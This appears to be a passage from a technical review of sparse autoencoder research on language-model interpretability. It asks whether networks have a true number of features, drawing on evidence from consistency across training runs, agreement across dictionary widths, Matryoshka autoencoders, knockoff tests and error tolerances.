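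Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistency is attainable and researchers should report it routinely. They also pair latents one to one, but their score is the average absolute cosine similarity of the paired decoder directions. Their best TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, scored 0.80. We can't compare this average directly with a share of 42 percent. The 83 percent of their pairs with a similarity above 0.58 is a closer comparison, though that test is looser than Paulo and Belrose's. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

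They tested the score on artificial data where the true features are known:

| True features | Latents | Similarity to the true features | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The first row uses only eight dimensions, where even unrelated directions have fairly similar partners. Two random sets of 16 directions would score about 0.6. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty scored 0.63 against the true features in this setting, which is hardly better than chance, so the TopK result of 0.97 is a real success. (In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, chance would give only about 0.14.)

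The second row shows that whole dictionaries can differ between runs even when a true set of features exists. Each dictionary contains close matches for nearly all 80 true features, yet the similarity score between runs is only 0.77. The surplus latents can account for this, since if 80 latents matched perfectly, the other 80 would need an average similarity of 0.54 to produce that score. We should therefore ask how many latents reappear rather than expect all of them to.

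The width at which runs agree most may not be the true number of features, because Song and colleagues found that agreement depends on how common the latents are. In Pythia-160M, the average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. Wider dictionaries add rarer latents, which could make agreement fall with width, as Paulo and Belrose observed, whether or not the width has passed the true number.

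### Latents that reappear almost every time

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on the same GPT-2 layer to estimate how often each latent reappears across training runs. They counted a latent as present in another run if some decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

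The number of latents that reappear in at least 95 percent of runs depends on the training method, so a feature count that treats only those latents as the true features does too. The last column below is calculated from the reported shares.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Variance explained | Stable share | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 13,300 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 10,200 |
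| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 10,100 |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 8,600 |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 8,200 |

All five dictionaries describe the same layer, so the number of stable latents depends on more than the network. The table also shows that a method can be very consistent but still reconstruct less well than the others.

Paulo and Belrose likewise found L1 autoencoders more consistent than TopK ones, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. The difference in scoring may explain some of this disagreement. Song and colleagues average over every latent, and their L1 dictionaries had many rarely active latents that matched poorly.

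### When disagreement is the optimiser's fault

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the loss function's many local optima. This explanation weakens the argument against a true number of features, because there could still be a single best dictionary that no run has reached.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents under four conditions:

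- Both runs have the same underlying objective.
- The average loss on each sample converges to the average over all possible activations.
- Training finds the minimum.
- All minima contain the same latents, apart from their order.

Only a failure of the last condition would be evidence against a privileged set of features, and only against a set defined by this loss. Runs could also disagree because one of the other conditions failed.

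In practice, too little training data is part of the problem. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of latents after 5 million tokens of training had a strict match in a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, rising to 29 percent after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to its final quality much earlier, so good reconstruction does not show that the latents have settled.

More training doesn't remove the disagreement entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of latents that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8 percent. These latents occupy fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones do, and the region they occupy is similar from run to run. This suggests that different runs often end up with different axes for the same space, as with the 20 features in a plane, though it doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises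 this way.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a latent is correct either. Since sparsity favors absorption, every run could learn the same latent for "starts with S, except short". But agreement does reflect something the network learned, because the share of stable latents fell sharply on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of that network's latents could still score well, so a convincing explanation is weaker evidence for a feature than its reappearance across runs.

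### Agreement across widths

Leask and colleagues found that 57 percent of the latents in a 1,536-latent dictionary had a match in a 768-latent one. If each match had to be unique, at most 50 percent could have matched, however stable the features were. A fairer test is whether the smaller dictionary's latents have matches in the larger ones.

Peng and colleagues ran this test on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73 percent of the directions for one model and 69 percent for the other had a match above 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components.

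They also predict that a parent latent lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. The table shows how often one such latent, for text that starts with "a", fires on three groups of these texts.

| Dictionary size | Starts with "ab" | Starts with "ap" | Starts with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The parent does come back, but this may not be because the dictionary is wider. Peng and colleagues also increased the number of active latents from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When they used 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. At least some splitting therefore seems to come from too low an L0, which supports the view that latents such as "ab" were composites of a parent and a child.

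Peng and colleagues make the strongest recent case for a finite set of features like the one Bricken and colleagues conjectured. They assume that such a set exists and prove that, if L0 is right, dictionaries recover the most common features first as they grow. But the theorem covers a feature only if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features whose frequency rank exceeds the dictionary's width.

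Suppose there are 10 million features, with frequency inversely proportional to rank. The features ranked beyond 131,072 then have a combined frequency more than four times that of the most common feature. In this case, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the constant is below about a quarter, though simulated dictionaries recover far more than the theorem guarantees.

Roughly 2,900 of 4,096 directions persist across dictionary widths up to 131,072, but this persistence also doesn't establish the total number of features. And embedding models may differ from the inner layers of a language model, on which Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory.

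### A nested family of dictionaries

A set of features could also be real without having one correct size. A small dictionary might contain broad features, and a larger one might keep them and add finer ones. In ordinary training, the larger dictionary can discard the broad features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require it to keep them by training several dictionaries nested inside one another.

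Their main autoencoder has 65,536 latents in a fixed order. It is trained to reconstruct each activation five times, using only the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all of them. The loss adds up the five squared errors. Early latents have to be broadly useful because four of the reconstructions leave out some or all of the later ones.

The earlier absorption example, in which "starts with S" fires on 25 percent of tokens and "short" on 5 percent, shows why this helps. If the first stage contains only the parent's latent and it fires on every S word, the average error is 0.05, because the stage misses "short". If "short" absorbs the parent, the parent's latent does not fire on those tokens and the error rises to 0.10. With λ = 0.1, absorption reduces the L1 penalty by only about 0.003, which is less than the 0.05 increase in error, so it now raises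 the total loss.

However, the first stage has its own bias. The single direction that minimises its error is tilted about 13 degrees from the parent towards "short", which is a small case of the hedging that Shi and colleagues describe.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with 40 active latents per token. The absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary. Identifying each first letter took one latent instead of three. Variance explained fell from 72 to 70 percent, and training took about 50 percent longer.

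Matryoshka autoencoders still have several problems. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) finds that they are prone to a softer form of absorption, which a test that only checks whether the parent fires would miss. *Tree SAE* (2026) cites a toy hierarchy that Matryoshka autoencoders could not fully reconstruct. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same latents recur across runs or sparsity levels.

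Nesting also requires the experimenter to choose five dictionary sizes instead of one. Another version draws the sizes at random during training from a distribution that favours small ones, so the loss is an average over many widths, much as if there were a prior over K. But training never updates that distribution, so it produces no posterior. The method reduces the harm from a poor choice of width, but it doesn't estimate a correct width.

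### What later layers can distinguish

Reconstruction error treats all directions alike, but the network's later layers do not. One could count two directions as one feature if later layers respond to them in the same way. Nonlinear steps in those layers can single out particular directions, whereas weighted sums alone could not, because a change in the weights could undo any change of axes. For example, each neuron in the next layer of GPT-2 small applies a nonlinear function to one weighted sum of its inputs, which gives a definite list of 3,072 directions.

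But these directions belong to neurons, which often respond to mixtures of unrelated things. So the directions a network's computation privileges may not be the features people want to count.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer more encouraging evidence. They fed reconstructed activations back into GPT-2 with either stable or unstable latents removed. They removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their firing less often, but this still worsened the model's next-token predictions much less than removing stable latents did. The latents that reappear are therefore mostly the ones that matter to the network's output.

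This doesn't show that the stable latents are the right units, because removing a composite or an absorbing latent would also harm predictions. A more direct test would replace pairs of related latents with a single shared latent and measure how much each merger affects the network's predictions. If most mergers had either almost no effect or a large one, the gap between the two groups would be a natural place to stop splitting. If the effects varied smoothly, researchers would have to choose a cut-off.

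### Testing latents one at a time

Another approach is to test each latent and count those that pass. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the expected share of false discoveries. It works as follows:

1. Make a decoy for each latent. The decoys have the same correlations as the real latents but contain no extra information about the label being predicted.
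2. Train a classifier to predict the label from the real latents and the decoys together.
3. Score each latent by the size of its weight minus the size of its decoy's weight.
4. Keep the latents whose scores exceed a threshold.

An irrelevant latent is as likely to get a negative score as a positive one, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive scores belong to irrelevant latents.

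Enkhbayar tested whether each of the 512 most active latents in a 32,768-latent dictionary for Pythia-70M distinguished positive from negative film reviews. With the false discovery rate set at 10 percent, 129 passed. He concludes that about a quarter of these latents carry real information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

The second half of that conclusion goes too far. A latent that fails the test may still be relevant to sentiment, since the test may have too little data to detect the connection. And a latent for base64 text could be a good feature and still fail, because it has nothing to do with film reviews. The guarantee is also only approximate here, because the decoys are generated as if activations were Gaussian, while most latents are zero most of the time.

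The test also doesn't settle how to count split latents. In the standard version of the method, a latent passes only if it adds information beyond what all the others provide. Two identical latents would therefore both fail, while two children of a split latent could both pass if each carries some separate information. The count of 129 is for one dictionary and one label. A different width could change it, so the method can't be used to choose the width.

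### A number for each tolerance

Even without a privileged set of features, there can be a number of features relative to an error tolerance, which the last step of the argument overlooks. For a fixed number of active latents and a fixed error measure, let K(ε) be the size of the smallest dictionary whose error is at most ε. This number exists if any dictionary meets the tolerance, even if many different dictionaries of that size would do equally well. It also avoids the divergence that a slightly wrong model causes, because any misfit smaller than ε is within the tolerance.

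The number of features can depend heavily on the tolerance ε. Under the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, with 32 active latents, tightening ε from 0.42 to 0.36 requires a dictionary eight times as wide.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the importance of latents in ordinary dictionaries follows a power law. Suppose importance falls with rank r as r to the power −1.5, and the contributions add up. If we keep only the K most important latents, the share of importance left out falls roughly as 1/√K. Making the tolerance for this omitted share ten times stricter therefore requires about a hundred times as many latents, compared with about ten times as many if the exponent were −2.

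If a network had 5,000 equally important features and little else, K(ε), the number of features needed to meet an error tolerance ε, would stay near 5,000 over a wide range of tolerances. That plateau would be good evidence for a true number of features. A power law has no plateau, so every tolerance gives a different number, and the data give no reason to prefer one.

The task a dictionary is used for can instead determine how much error is tolerable, which gives a reason for Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a width for the task. In the vision model that Fel and colleagues studied, depth estimation tolerated less error than image classification. Someone studying depth in that model may therefore need a larger dictionary than someone studying classification, and neither would be wrong about the number of features.
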